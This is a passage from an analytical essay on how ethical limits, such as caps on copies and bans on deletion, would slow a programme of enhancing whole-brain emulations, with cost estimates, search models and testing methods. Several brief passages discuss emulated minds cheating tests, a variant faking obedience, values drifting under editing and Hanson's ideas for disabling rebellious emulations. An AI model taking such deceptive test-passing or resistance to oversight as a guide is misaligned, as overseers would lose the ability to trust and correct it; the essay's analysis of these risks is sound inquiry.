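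A range from 2 to 32 is too wide to be of much use. The estimates differ partly because some economists count research spending and others count researchers, and many use patents as a stand-in for ideas. Sequeira and Neves found signs that journals had favoured some results over others. They also found that estimates tend to be higher when effort is measured in labour, which is closer to the case of emulated scientists, and lower when the data cover only rich countries.

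It is also unclear whether emulations would add more or less to research than the same number of ordinary researchers. A country that expands its research usually has to hire people who are less suited to the work, whereas a programme of emulations could run a hundred copies of its best scientist. But those copies would have the same training and habits, and may well all have the same ideas. They would need to divide up the problems deliberately, or spend long enough apart to start thinking differently.

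These figures probably exaggerate how much a cap would slow enhancement. The ethical limits mostly protect the variants, so the restrained team could still employ ordinary scientists or use AI systems to design edits. A factor of 32 would apply only if the cap also covered the research staff, nobody else could do their work, and the mild estimate of diminishing returns were correct. For the variants themselves, the best-of-n model is a better guide and gives a factor of roughly 1.5.

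### Tests that take months

Both teams also face a minimum length for each round. Some abilities can be measured quickly. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) reviews the standard tests that could show whether an emulation matches the original person. One tests working memory by showing the subject a series of letters and having them respond whenever the current letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Another uses a puzzle to test planning. A variant could finish either test in minutes, and a thousand variants could take them at once.

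But a mathematician's value depends largely on what she can do over months. The team would want to know whether a variant can learn an unfamiliar field, whether she recognises when an approach has failed, and whether her judgement holds up after a long run of disappointments. Linssen and Koene note that learning in the brain takes place over days to years. The team can't find out what a variant would know after a thousand hours of study by running a thousand copies of her for an hour each.

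Suppose each variant needs six subjective months of testing and emulations run at five times human speed. A round then takes at least 36 days however many copies there are, and fifty rounds take five years. If the restrained team needs 77 rounds because of its cap, it takes seven years and eight months. That is still about 1.5 times as long, but the delay is now more than two and a half years.

When tests are long, some ethical safeguards also add relatively little delay. If the restrained team spends a week on consent and welfare reviews in every round, its 36-day rounds become about 1.2 times as long. If the tests took only a day, the same week would make each round eight times as long.

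An impatient team could pick a provisional winner after a week of short tests and start the next round from her while her long test continued. If she later turned out to have a serious problem, the team would go back to the last sound template and discard everything it had built since. A team that is free to delete variants would lose little by taking this risk, but a team that isn't would have to keep and look after everyone descended from the failed template, perhaps thousands of people. Starting rounds early is probably the best way to turn extra copies into speed, but it works only if the short tests are right most of the time.

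Linssen and Koene say that there is no agreed set of tests for an emulation, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient to show a good match with the original person. They also warn that people sometimes fake good or bad results, and that becoming an emulation may itself change someone's personality and goals. They suggest giving the first tests directly after the upload, before such changes build up. An enhancement programme would also need this baseline to check that an edit that improved a variant's mathematics had changed nothing else.

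### How many emulations the world's chips could run

All of these comparisons assume that somebody can afford 10,000 variants. At the costs estimated in 2026, nobody could.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were in operation, and the world's stock had tripled within a year. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction in July 2026, have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 per cent of all deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100s, which could run about 2,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each.

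The figure is very rough. An emulation might need half as many chips or twice as many, so the total could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 4,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also converts other chips into H100s by how many simple arithmetic operations they can perform per second, whatever their memory. One of Google's chips, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s. Memory is the main limit on an emulation, so the true number could be higher or lower depending on which chips people have bought.

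No team would get all the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, one of the largest users, had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Those chips could have run about 85 emulations if OpenAI had used them for nothing else, so a cap of 100 copies would make no difference to a team of that size. Testing 10,000 variants in batches of 85 would take almost twelve years per round, if each test lasted six months for the emulation and ran at five times human speed.

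The cap would begin to matter as computing became cheaper. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If one company's stock of chips grew at that rate from the end of 2025, it could run more than 100 emulations within a few months and more than 10,000 after about five years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

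Slower growth would still add up before the first human emulation, since even Schons's optimistic guess for that is the late 2040s. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If that continued and spending stayed flat, the money that could run 85 emulations at the end of 2025 would run more than 4,000 by the end of 2040. A cap of 100 would then apply from the first day and mean about 1.45 times as many rounds as without it. But if a faithful emulation needed ten times as many chips, the same money would run only about 430, and the cap would mean about 1.2 times as many rounds.

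## Deleting, pausing or keeping failed versions

A team that tests 10,000 variants and builds on the best one must deal with 9,999 failures before the next round. Shulman thinks the ability to delete them is essential. Deletion speeds up the search only by freeing processors, but it also erases the record of the variant's brain and, on some views, ends a life.

A team can pause each failed version and move her state to storage, which frees the hardware without erasing her. Shulman's method of saving a worker at her most alert already assumes that a firm can store its emulations regularly, and failed versions could go into the same storage.

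### The price of a pause

Amazon Web Services sells its cheapest archive storage for $1 per terabyte per month (*Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*). At 4 petabytes, storing one emulation would cost about $4,000 a month, while running it on 20,000 rented chips would cost about $29 million a month. A month of storage would therefore cost about as much as six minutes of running. The storage estimate is probably too high, because the figure of 20,000 chips assumes a pruned emulation, which would take up only about half the space.

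Suppose a programme runs 1,000 variants in each of fifty rounds and stores every failure. By the end it has about 50,000 people in storage, at a cost of $200 million a month. The same money would pay to run only seven emulations, and is less than 1 per cent of what the team spends on running 1,000. Running seven fewer variants in a round of 1,000 would make almost no difference to how good the best one is.

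Shanklin (2026), in *The Rise In Drive Prices Is Being Driven By AI*, reports that solid-state drives and hard drives have both doubled in price because AI data centres need so much storage. Renting chips has also become more expensive. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the going rate in mid-October well above the $2 assumed here, which would raise the cost of running an emulation to $40 million a month. If archive storage cost ten times as much, it would still come to about a seventh of 1 per cent of the $29 million. Scale might be more of a problem, because the 50,000 states would fill nearly seven million 30-terabyte hard drives, and a list price may not hold for an order that size.

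The team could shrink the archive by saving the template once and recording only how each variant differs from it. If a subjective month of study altered a tenth of a variant's synapses, her file might be about a tenth of the full size. To save even more space, the team could keep only the template, the edit and a log of everything the variant saw and heard. If the software always gives the same result from the same inputs, replaying the log would recreate her exactly. But this would be a terrible way to preserve someone who suffered, because she would go through everything again. The replay would also take as much computing as the original run.

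Archive services also charge for reading data back. Rojas (2026), in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month*, calculates that retrieving a file from Amazon's cheapest tier costs as much as storing it for 20 months, or about $80,000 for an emulation. Blocks and Files reports a slower bulk rate that would cut this to $10,000, with a wait of up to 48 hours for data on this scale. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon S3*, the team would also pay for at least 180 days of storage, even if it restarted the variant after a week. These charges matter little because running the emulation costs $40,000 an hour.

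The large expense comes from running the failed versions after a restart. Running all 50,000 for a year would cost about $17.5 trillion at 2026 prices, so a team that pauses them has mostly postponed this expense. Postponing it may be right. If chips keep becoming 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, as Epoch AI has found they have been, running one variant for a year would cost less than $50,000 after 34 years. Storing it until then would cost about $1.6 million at the current price, which is less than the cost of running it for two days at 2026 prices. The case for waiting depends on the trend lasting for decades and on somebody still paying for the archive.

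### Whether deletion or a long pause wrongs anyone

People who think deletion is no worse than a forgotten evening would say that the team owes the failures nothing. Hanson predicted in 1994 that this attitude would spread. He imagined a copy made for a risky venture, knowing that it will probably run out of money and face "eviction" from its brain and body. People who regard eviction as death will turn such ventures down, while those who regard it as forgetting a party will accept and, when a venture pays off, can afford more copies of themselves. If he is right, most emulations may eventually think this way, but only because people who think this way multiply faster, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that they are correct.

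Deleting an edited variant destroys her changed personality as well as her memories. If an edit failed to improve her mathematics but left her more patient, or fond of music that the original disliked, restoring the template wouldn't bring that person back.

The opposing view is that deleting a variant kills her. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad because it may involve suffering and always ends experience and identity irreversibly. A pause also stops her experience, but it need not hurt, and the team can reverse it. By this account, a paused variant hasn't died, and pausing someone in distress is a kindness because it ends the distress at once and a later engineer may still repair her.

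But pausing her seems to give her nothing if nobody ever restarts her. She experiences nothing whether she is stored or deleted. If deletion wrongs her by taking away her future, permanent storage takes away just as much. An article reposted on MacSurfer includes "perpetual hibernation" in Sandberg's list of ethical problems with emulation.

Storing a failed version gives her a chance of being restarted. If she has a 10 per cent chance of waking to another fifty years of life, storage gives her five expected years, compared with none if she is deleted. The team can improve her chances by setting money aside, naming a trustee, and fixing in advance the price of computing at which the trustee must restart her. These arrangements cost money but hardly slow the search for enhancements. Without them, a rule against deletion preserves her file but does little to ensure that anyone restarts her.

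Some variants might still prefer deletion. Hanson warned that an emulation who loses even one copy to pirates could end up with millions of illicit copies "tortured into working as slaves". An archive of 50,000 people who can't defend themselves would be an obvious target, and encryption protects them only as long as nobody steals the keys. A variant might also prefer not to wake decades later among strangers. Banning deletion even with a variant's consent would override these wishes, and it would make no difference to the programme's speed because storage is so cheap.

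### Giving failures a running life

The costs are very different if the team owes each failure a life that continues now. Suppose that each one keeps a fraction q of the computing power that she used during testing, so that she lives at a fraction q of her former speed. After the first round, the failures occupy a share q of the hardware permanently, and the team fills the rest with new variants. Nearly all of those fail too and keep their own share, so that

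free capacity after k rounds = (1 − q)^k × starting capacity

The table shows this calculation for a team that starts with room for 10,000 variants, never gets more hardware, and runs tests at five times human speed. A failed version living at human speed therefore needs a fifth of the computing power of one being tested. The last column gives the number of rounds the team needs to match an unrestricted team's progress after 50 rounds, based on the bell-curve model of the best of n variants.

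| Share kept by each failure (q) | Life it pays for, per calendar year | Rounds until free capacity halves | Free capacity after 50 rounds | Rounds to match 50 unrestricted ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 days | 69 | 61% | 51 |
| 5% | 3 months | 14 | 8% | 56 |
| 10% | 6 months | 7 | 0.5% | 70 |
| 20% | 1 year | 3 | Almost none | Out of reach |

Running failed versions very slowly barely delays the team. At 10 per cent of full speed, the team needs only 1.4 times as many rounds as an unrestricted team, even though it loses 99.5 per cent of its free capacity in 50 rounds, because most of the benefit of a large search comes from the first few hundred variants. But in its last rounds it has room for fewer than ten variants, and it could never match 60 unrestricted rounds. At 20 per cent, it runs out of room after about 40 rounds, having got about as far as the unrestricted team gets in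 25. If failed versions kept running at full speed, the programme would end after one round, and only in that case is Shulman's word "essential" literally true.

New hardware changes this a good deal. Suppose the team's budget is fixed, computing becomes 30 per cent cheaper each year, and a round takes 36 days. Capacity then grows by about 2.6 per cent a round. If g is this growth and q is the share of her computing power that each failed version keeps, the free share of the hardware falls towards g ÷ (g + q), which is 21 per cent when q is a tenth and 12 per cent when q is a fifth. With that much hardware free, the team needs only 10 to 20 per cent more rounds than an unrestricted team whose hardware grows at the same rate. It can therefore keep failed versions running even at human speed, as long as its capacity keeps growing.

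Slowing an emulation down might save nothing, because she needs the same memory at any speed and could still occupy all 20,000 chips at a tenth of full speed. Instead, ten failed versions could share one set of chips, each running at full speed for one day in ten and spending the other nine on disk. At a gigabyte per second, each chip could reload its 80 gigabytes in under a minute and a half. This would need faster disks than an archive uses. At the standard rate that Rojas quotes, they would cost about $92,000 a month for each failed version, roughly 3 per cent of the cost of her running time.

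A slow life would then be a series of pauses, each with a guaranteed end. The team could lengthen the pauses. If it woke each failed version for one day a year, she would live five subjective days for just under $1 million, and free capacity would take about 250 rounds to halve. This answers the objection to a pause that nobody plans to end. It may not be a decent life, though, since fifty years would pass outside while she lived 250 days. Waking the failed versions in groups would at least give them company.

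### The argument over eviction

Hanson and Shulman argued about who would pay for such lives in a series of 2008 blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Shulman asked readers to picture millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, who rent space in a Google data centre and are all expert in one programming language. A new language arrives, and copies of a rival called Bob offer to do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay their rent and know that Google will soon evict them, which would kill them. Shulman doubted that they would accept this. They might turn to politics or violence, and could find allies among the many other emulations who expected the same fate.

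Hanson replied that ordinary people in poor societies have accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive elderly, and that "being rich we can afford luxurious attitudes". He allowed that lenders might have to promise emulations some minimum retirement, "perhaps immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality". But he thought that cultures that could avoid such guarantees and still have only rare revolts would have a "substantial competitive advantage". He suggested preventing revolts by, for example, fitting bodies with hardware that can disable them, choosing emulations who stay peaceful in simulated uprisings, and having copies of the same person shut emulations down. Shulman answered that methods powerful enough to prevent revolts would also let one group take control of the world.

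Hanson also argued that a possible person would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. Shulman objected that people who don't exist yet can't be party to a deal. By the same objection, the enhancement team can't defend how it treats a failed version by saying that she would have agreed to it in order to exist.

Hanson's prediction about competition is more plausible for the labour market than for enhancement. In his scenario, wages fall almost to the cost of running an emulation, so a firm that spends 1 per cent more on each worker may lose everything to one that doesn't. In an enhancement programme, giving each failed version 1 per cent of her former computing power adds one round in fifty, or about five weeks in five years. A rival could exploit a five-week lead only if events were moving extremely fast. Shulman considers economies that double in size every few weeks, where such a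 delay might matter.

Deletion also has drawbacks that neither of them considers in this context. An unrestricted team has to spend resources on keeping its variants from resisting. A variant who knows that low scorers die also has a strong reason to cheat, which makes the tests less accurate. If cheating lowered their accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7, the team would need 14 per cent more rounds, a much greater loss than storing every failure would cause. The team could try to hide what happens to low scorers, but it would have to deceive thousands of copies of a good mathematician in every round.

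## Whether blind trial and error can improve a brain

The earlier comparison between 100 variants and 10,000 assumed that an edit is as likely to help as to harm. Shulman expects most edits to do harm, and Hanson doubts that editing would achieve much. If Hanson is right, a team would lose little by giving up brute-force search. But if most edits do harm and a few help a lot, the loss could be far greater than the factor of 1.5 from the simple model.

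### Hanson's case for a few tweaks

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson concludes that nobody could usefully reorganise an emulation "beyond a limited set of tweaks", because engineers would still understand brains poorly. The set might not be tiny, since his forecast of falling wages supposes that 1,000 useful tweaks are available by the time 1,000 people have been scanned. But in the chapter *Variations* he predicts an early burst of exploration, after which the range of workable tweaks grows slowly and "perhaps does not add much value". Shulman's 2008 blog post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* quotes a similar prediction by Hanson about the cost of running emulations. Engineers would easily cut it by several orders of magnitude, but further savings would quickly become hard to find. This prediction concerns efficiency rather than ability, although cheaper emulations would let both teams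 run more variants.

Hanson defended his view in a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016). He compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, the machine instructions without the source code that programmers can read. He argued that even with dozens of such programs to compare, it would be very hard to work out a general design. Rafal Smigrodzki, another list member, objected that brains are modular, since a few hundred electrodes and some signal processing can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. Hanson replied that one example doesn't show that brains are any more modular than ordinary software, which programmers struggle to reorganise once it is old.

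His essay *How Does Brain Code Differ?* explains why brains might be so tangled. A programmer can write a new function in a blank file, but evolution had little room to add brain tissue, which takes up space and uses a lot of energy, so it had to keep fitting new functions into existing circuits. The resulting brain is well integrated but densely connected throughout, so a change to one part is likely to disturb others.

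Even slight disturbances to a brain can make it much less useful. Hanson points out in *Chace on Age of Em* that people on recreational drugs are very close copies of their normal selves, yet are worth much less at most jobs. Removing an apparent weakness may also backfire. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander predicted that employers would edit out their emulations' sex drive and wandering thoughts. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that a wandering mind helps people notice hidden problems, and that breaks make workers more productive. Sotala's idea of removing boredom might fail in the same way, since a mathematician who never got bored could spend years on a hopeless approach.

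### The case for searching anyway

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon agrees that the brain looks like spaghetti code but argues that "if evolution can try variations, so can we." Evolution improved brains without any understanding of them, although it took millions of years and enormous numbers of animals.

Brains can also survive severe damage. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children later walk, talk and attend school. Hanson accepts that brains tolerate local damage better than software does. He also sees little sign that the brain's older, evolved systems have become harder to change usefully. This counts against his argument because it suggests they can still be improved.

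But a brain that can survive damage isn't necessarily easy to improve. Children recover from such surgery partly because their brains are still developing, and adults usually recover less. Brains also evolved to cope with injury and ageing, but not with an engineer changing one kind of receptor in every cell at once. A tenth of a milligram of LSD can transform someone's experience for hours, while a small stroke may go unnoticed.

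A reader commenting on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gave a more general reason for doubt. The reader argued that if evolution could have made a change to the brain but didn't, the change probably does nothing for reproduction or harms it. An edit that raises intelligence must therefore have a drawback or have been out of evolution's reach. Another reader replied that evolution may not have finished, especially if people are still competing to outwit each other.

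The drawbacks may not matter to an emulation. She has no skull to limit the size of her brain, and she doesn't need to find food for it. An edit that doubled a brain region's energy use could be disastrous for a hunter-gatherer but only slightly raise an emulation's electricity bill. The search is therefore most likely to find improvements among edits that evolution rejected for reasons that no longer apply, and there could be many of these.

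### What drugs, stimulation and genes suggest

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled trials of three stimulants. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved test scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, or about three IQ points, and modafinil improved them by about 0.1. Dextroamphetamine had no clear benefit.

Simple tests may miss harms that show up on harder problems. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults the same three drugs or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. On the drugs, people worked harder but chose less well. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate. This is discouraging for a programme that starts with a good mathematician, although some of the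 reversal could be due to chance.

Brain stimulation gives mixed results. Grover, Fayzullina and colleagues (2023) pooled more than 100 studies of weak alternating current applied to the scalp and found modest to moderate improvements in thinking. The gains were mostly on particular tests, and they don't show that stimulation makes anyone better at research.

Common gene variants have smaller effects still. Lee, Wedow and colleagues (2018) compared the genes of 1.1 million people and linked more than a thousand variants to time spent in education. A typical variant was associated with less than two extra weeks of schooling. Such small effects can add up, so there could be many useful edits even if no single edit has a large effect. But some of the association comes from family background rather than a direct effect on the brain.

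This evidence probably understates what edits could do. Drugs spread throughout the body, cause tolerance, and have to be safe for the heart and liver, whereas an engineer could change one receptor in one brain region and reset it every morning. Trials also report average effects, while the engineers only need to find what works for this mathematician. Even so, none of the evidence shows that a large general improvement is possible. It suggests that small gains exist and that large losses are much easier to produce.

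### When most edits do harm

The best-of-n model can include edits that do harm on average. Suppose their effects still follow a bell curve, but one centred below the template's ability. The team finds the best variant without error and keeps the template if no variant beats it. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the edits' effects.

| Average harm from an edit | Share of edits that help | Gain from 100 variants | Gain from 10,000 variants | Rounds the smaller team needs, relative to the larger |
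|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 16% | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 times |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.04 | 0.9 | 23 times |

If the average edit is two standard deviations worse than the template, the larger team gains about three and a half times as much per round as the smaller team. At three standard deviations, the smaller team's 100 variants include an improvement in only about one round in eight, so it usually starts the next round with the same template. A team that can support only 20 variants would need about 12 times as many rounds as the larger team at two standard deviations, and more than 100 times as many at three.

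Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Shulman expects most edits to impair the copy, which rules out only the top row. The later rows also depend heavily on the shape of the bell curve's upper tail, and the drug trials provide almost no evidence about it.

Ethical limits therefore slow enhancement most where edits are risky and poorly understood, which is also where the search harms the most people. In the third row, an unrestricted team that runs 50 rounds creates 500,000 variants and makes about 489,000 of them worse. The capped team needs 177 rounds to reach the same ability, but it creates only 17,700 variants and harms about a twenty-eighth as many people.

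### The number of things to adjust

The team can also make smaller edits. In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher compared a mutation to a random adjustment of a microscope that is slightly out of focus. A tiny turn of a knob has almost an even chance of improving the image, while a large turn will probably make it worse. If the microscope has many knobs and they all turn at random, even a moderate adjustment usually makes the image worse, because few combinations of turns improve it.

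Suppose a variant's ability depends on d settings, and her shortfall from the best possible ability grows with the square of her distance from the best combination. Halving the size of random edits then halves their average harm relative to the standard deviation of their effects. The team with 10,000 variants does best with fairly large edits, whose average harm is about 1.9 standard deviations, while the team with 100 does best with smaller ones, at about 1.3. If both teams use their best edit size, the smaller team needs 2.4 times as many rounds. The factor of 23 applies only when smaller edits aren't an option, perhaps because they would have no effect.

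Both teams slow down as the number of settings grows. With 1,000 settings, the larger team removes half of the shortfall in about 46 rounds and the smaller one in about 110. At 36 days a round, this takes the larger team about four and a half years and the smaller one about eleven. With a million settings, the larger team would need about 4,600 years. It would still be 2.4 times as fast as the smaller team, but this would no longer matter because neither would finish in a useful amount of time.

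Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) give a more general version of this result in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*. They studied methods that try random changes and compare the results. On well-behaved problems with a single peak, these methods need up to about d times as many steps as methods that use the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement for all the settings together. A brain's ability is unlikely to be so well behaved, and if there are many separate peaks, a blind search can also get stuck on a low one.

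No team could tune a brain's trillions of synapses one by one through blind search, so it would have to adjust properties that many cells share, such as how strongly a type of receptor responds or how quickly connections change with learning. Settings that don't affect the emulation don't slow the search, but a brain's parts are so interconnected that most settings probably have some effect.

This brings the search back to something like Hanson's limited set of tweaks, but a limited set doesn't guarantee a small speed gap. If only 1,000 edits were worth trying, the larger team could test them all in one round, and the smaller team would need ten rounds, or about a year. If there were 1,000 useful edits but only 2.3 per cent of candidates helped, finding them all would mean testing about 44,000 candidates. With one candidate per variant, the larger team would need five rounds, or six months,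 and the smaller team would need 440 rounds, or 43 years.

The gap is large because each candidate is a separate test, and the team can keep every useful edit instead of only the best. It would matter much less if the edits interfered with each other, as Hanson's picture of the brain suggests many would. It would also shrink if the smaller team could safely test several edits in the same variant. Restraint would therefore slow enhancement only a little mainly if Hanson is right that the tweaks add little value, or if most are easy to find.

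### Values that change along the way

A search for ability can also cause value drift. Suppose an edit makes the mathematician less interested in her friends. She spends more time on mathematics and scores higher on the exam, which doesn't measure her interest in her friends, so the team builds the next generation from her. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

The team can't simply keep an emulation's values fixed and edit everything else. Hanson told John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that programmers can write a program's desires explicitly, but emulations inherit theirs from evolution's spaghetti code. If so, the circuits that make someone good at mathematics may overlap with those that make her patient or kind.

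Running fewer variants doesn't by itself stop values from drifting. If each winner's values differ from the template's by a random amount unrelated to her ability, the changes partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 50 rounds, it is about seven times the change in one round, and after 77 rounds about nine times. A capped team that needs more rounds to reach the same ability would end up with slightly more drift, unless it used the extra time to look for changes in values.

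Longer rounds could limit how far values drift, because the team could give each winner more time to study the method before anyone edits her again. She is more able than her predecessors and still shares most of the volunteer's values, so she has the means and a reason to look for ways to protect them. Eventually she might learn to improve herself with almost no further drift. A cautious team could also stop the search after a modest improvement and ask the improved minds to find a safer method.

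However, a mind whose values have already drifted will probably want to protect its new values rather than the volunteer's original ones. An unedited copy of the volunteer could judge the changes instead, but she might not understand what her edited successors were telling her.

The team could also reject any variant whose values had changed noticeably. Rejecting half the variants would reduce the gain per round by only about 5 per cent for a team with 10,000 variants and 10 per cent for a team with 100. If nine in ten were rejected, the reductions would be 16 and 39 per cent, and the smaller team would need 2.1 times as many rounds as the larger one, compared with 1.5 times if none were rejected.

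The tests could take much longer than choosing among the variants. Suppose that checking for drift adds six subjective months to each round, so that a round takes 73 days instead of 36. An unrestricted team that wants to keep the volunteer's values then needs ten years for 50 rounds, and a capped team needs about 15 years for 77, which is still about 1.5 times as long. But a rival that skips the checks finishes in five years, a third of the capped team's time. Half of the rival's speed comes from skipping the checks, a risk that anyone who cared about the volunteer's values would refuse.

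Shulman expects that competition could force emulations to accept edits that raise productivity but also the risk of insanity or changed values. In 1994 Hanson discussed attempts to change emulations' values by repeating experiments from the same saved state, using the equivalent of drugs or even torture. He didn't recommend such methods, but thought that if they worked, "someone somewhere would likely use them". He hoped employers wouldn't bother, because ordinary people already vary enough for them to find someone willing to do almost any job.

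Even a team that doesn't care about the volunteer's character has some reason to check for drift, since a very capable variant with new aims may stop working for the team. But the team might settle for a quick test of obedience, which a clever variant could pass by pretending. Slower rounds protect everyone only if every group able to edit emulations adopts them. Strict regulation or a single owner of the technology could make this happen, but a single owner with bad intentions might be more dangerous than several careless teams.

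## Careful methods that could recover the lost speed

The earlier calculations assume a team that searches blindly and learns very little from its failures. After each round, the team builds on the best variant and ignores what it could learn about edits from the others. It also tries every edit on a whole person, even when a simpler test would have shown the edit was harmful. A restrained team could partly make up for having fewer variants by learning more from each one.

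### Short tests before long ones

Engineers have a similar problem when they tune machine-learning models, because training a model with a single combination of settings may take days. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applies a method called successive halving. The engineer trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, gives the others more time, and repeats until one is left. *Hyperband* (2016), by Li, Jamieson and colleagues, by default keeps the best third at each stage instead of half.

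The table applies their version to 81 variants, with a full test of six subjective months.

| Stage | Variants tested | Length of each test | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 unit (about 2 days) | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 units (1 week) | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 units (3 weeks) | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 units (2 months) | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 units (6 months) | 81 |

The total is 405 units, whereas giving all 81 variants the full test would take 6,561. If the survivors resume where they stopped instead of starting again, the total falls to 297.

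Staged testing doesn't shorten the round, since the winner still needs her six subjective months. But it saves computing power and spares the other variants most of the test. Two thirds of them run for only about two days before the team pauses or deletes them. If deleting a variant is worse the longer she has lived since her last save, staged testing makes the deletions less bad.

Early scores can mislead. An edit that slowed the mathematician down at first but helped her after months of study would fail in the first two days. Li and colleagues point out that a tester can safely separate two candidates only when each one's early score is sure to be within half the gap between their final scores of its own final score. Their remedy is to run several schedules side by side, some with many candidates and very short first tests, others with a few candidates and long ones. With the numbers above,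 a complete set of schedules covers 143 variants for about 1,900 units, a sixth of what it would take to test them all fully, and ten of them take the full test. On a range of machine-learning problems, the method was 5 to 30 times faster than popular methods that predict which settings will work.

### Testing parts of a brain

In the early stages, the team could apply an edit to a model of one circuit, rather than to a whole person, and see whether the circuit still works. Linssen and Koene list measurements for this purpose, such as how often the neurons fire, how closely they synchronise and how the network responds to a stimulus. The team could then reject an edit that causes seizure-like activity in the circuit without anyone having experienced a seizure.

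This is only an improvement if the circuit itself can't suffer. According to Linssen and Koene, there is no agreement on which capacities give a mind moral status, though candidates include consciousness, a sense of self and the ability to act on one's own motives. Sandberg's principle of analogy offers a rough guide. Biologists keep retinas and thin slices of brain alive in dishes, and few people think this tissue suffers, so models of it are probably safe to use. A model of half a brain is not, since children who have lost a hemisphere are plainly conscious. The presumption that a model can't suffer gets weaker as the team joins more parts together, especially if they include the systems for pain and emotion, but a model with more parts is also likely to be a better guide to the whole brain.

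Circuit tests would help considerably even if they predicted whole-brain effects only moderately well. For example, a team with a cap of 100 whole variants could first try 10,000 edits on circuits, then fully test the most promising 100. If effects follow the same bell curve as before and full tests make no errors, a correlation of 0.5 between circuit scores and whole-brain effects means the team needs only 1.1 times as many rounds as one that tests all 10,000 edits on whole people. It needs 1.2 times as many at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.4 times as many at 0.1, which is hardly better than the 1.5 it would need without circuits.

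Drug companies have sometimes overestimated tests of this kind. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues compare two periods in the search for antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, researchers tried a few hundred compounds on living animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million compounds against single molecular targets, with less success. The older test was slow, but it included everything that happens to a drug in a body.

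Scannell and colleagues also explain that such a mistake can last because candidates that fail an early screen never reach the later tests, so nobody finds out how many of them were good. An enhancement team could check its circuit models by running whole-brain tests on a few randomly chosen edits that the models rejected. That would be a reasonable use of part of its quota under grade 1 or 2, but grade 3 would rule it out because the tests would expose people to edits the team expects to be bad.

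Some edits may help only through interactions that no single circuit contains. Such an edit's circuit score is random, so it has a one-in-three chance of passing a stage that keeps a third of the candidates. If the first two stages use circuits, it passes both one time in nine, and the team has to start with nine times as many candidates to find it. This shrinks the sixteenfold saving to less than twofold. With three circuit stages, the team would need 27 times as many candidates, and would have done better to give every variant the full test. Hidden harms are a simpler problem but a worse one, because the first whole person to receive the edit discovers them.

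### Letting past results choose the next edit

Bayesian optimisation is a way of choosing experiments one after another. A program fits a statistical model to all the results so far. The model predicts a score for every untried combination of settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then picks a combination with a high predicted score or high uncertainty, and updates the model with the result.

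Chemists and materials scientists have measured how many experiments guided search saves. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 comparisons of guided search with other methods, mostly random search or an evenly spaced grid. The other methods needed between 1.3 and 100 times as many experiments to reach the same result, with a median of 6 times. In one comparison, 50 expert chemists competed with a guided search program to improve a reaction with ten settings. The chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but the program had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them.

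Guided search may not achieve a sixfold saving with a brain. Nineteen of the 33 comparisons replayed old data instead of running new experiments, and none involved more than ten settings. Adesiji and colleagues found that guided search had a greater advantage on problems with more settings, up to that limit. But Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard versions of guided search did about as well as random search when there were very many settings. Versions designed for such problems assume that only a few settings matter, or that their effects add up. Hanson describes the brain as tangled, which makes both assumptions doubtful.

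Measurements of thinking are also very noisy. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) simulated the search for a brain stimulator's best settings. Standard methods became unreliable when the effect was smaller than 0.3 standard deviations of the noise. Most published effects of drugs and stimulation on the brain are below 0.5, and the effect on reaction time in one well-known human study was 0.185. The failing programs ran too many trials at the edges of the permitted range, which is a problem when those edges are the most extreme doses. A corrected version worked for effects as small as 0.1, although it adjusted only two settings and used 1,200 trials.

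Results from emulations should be less noisy than results from patients, because the team can compare copies that start from the same saved state.

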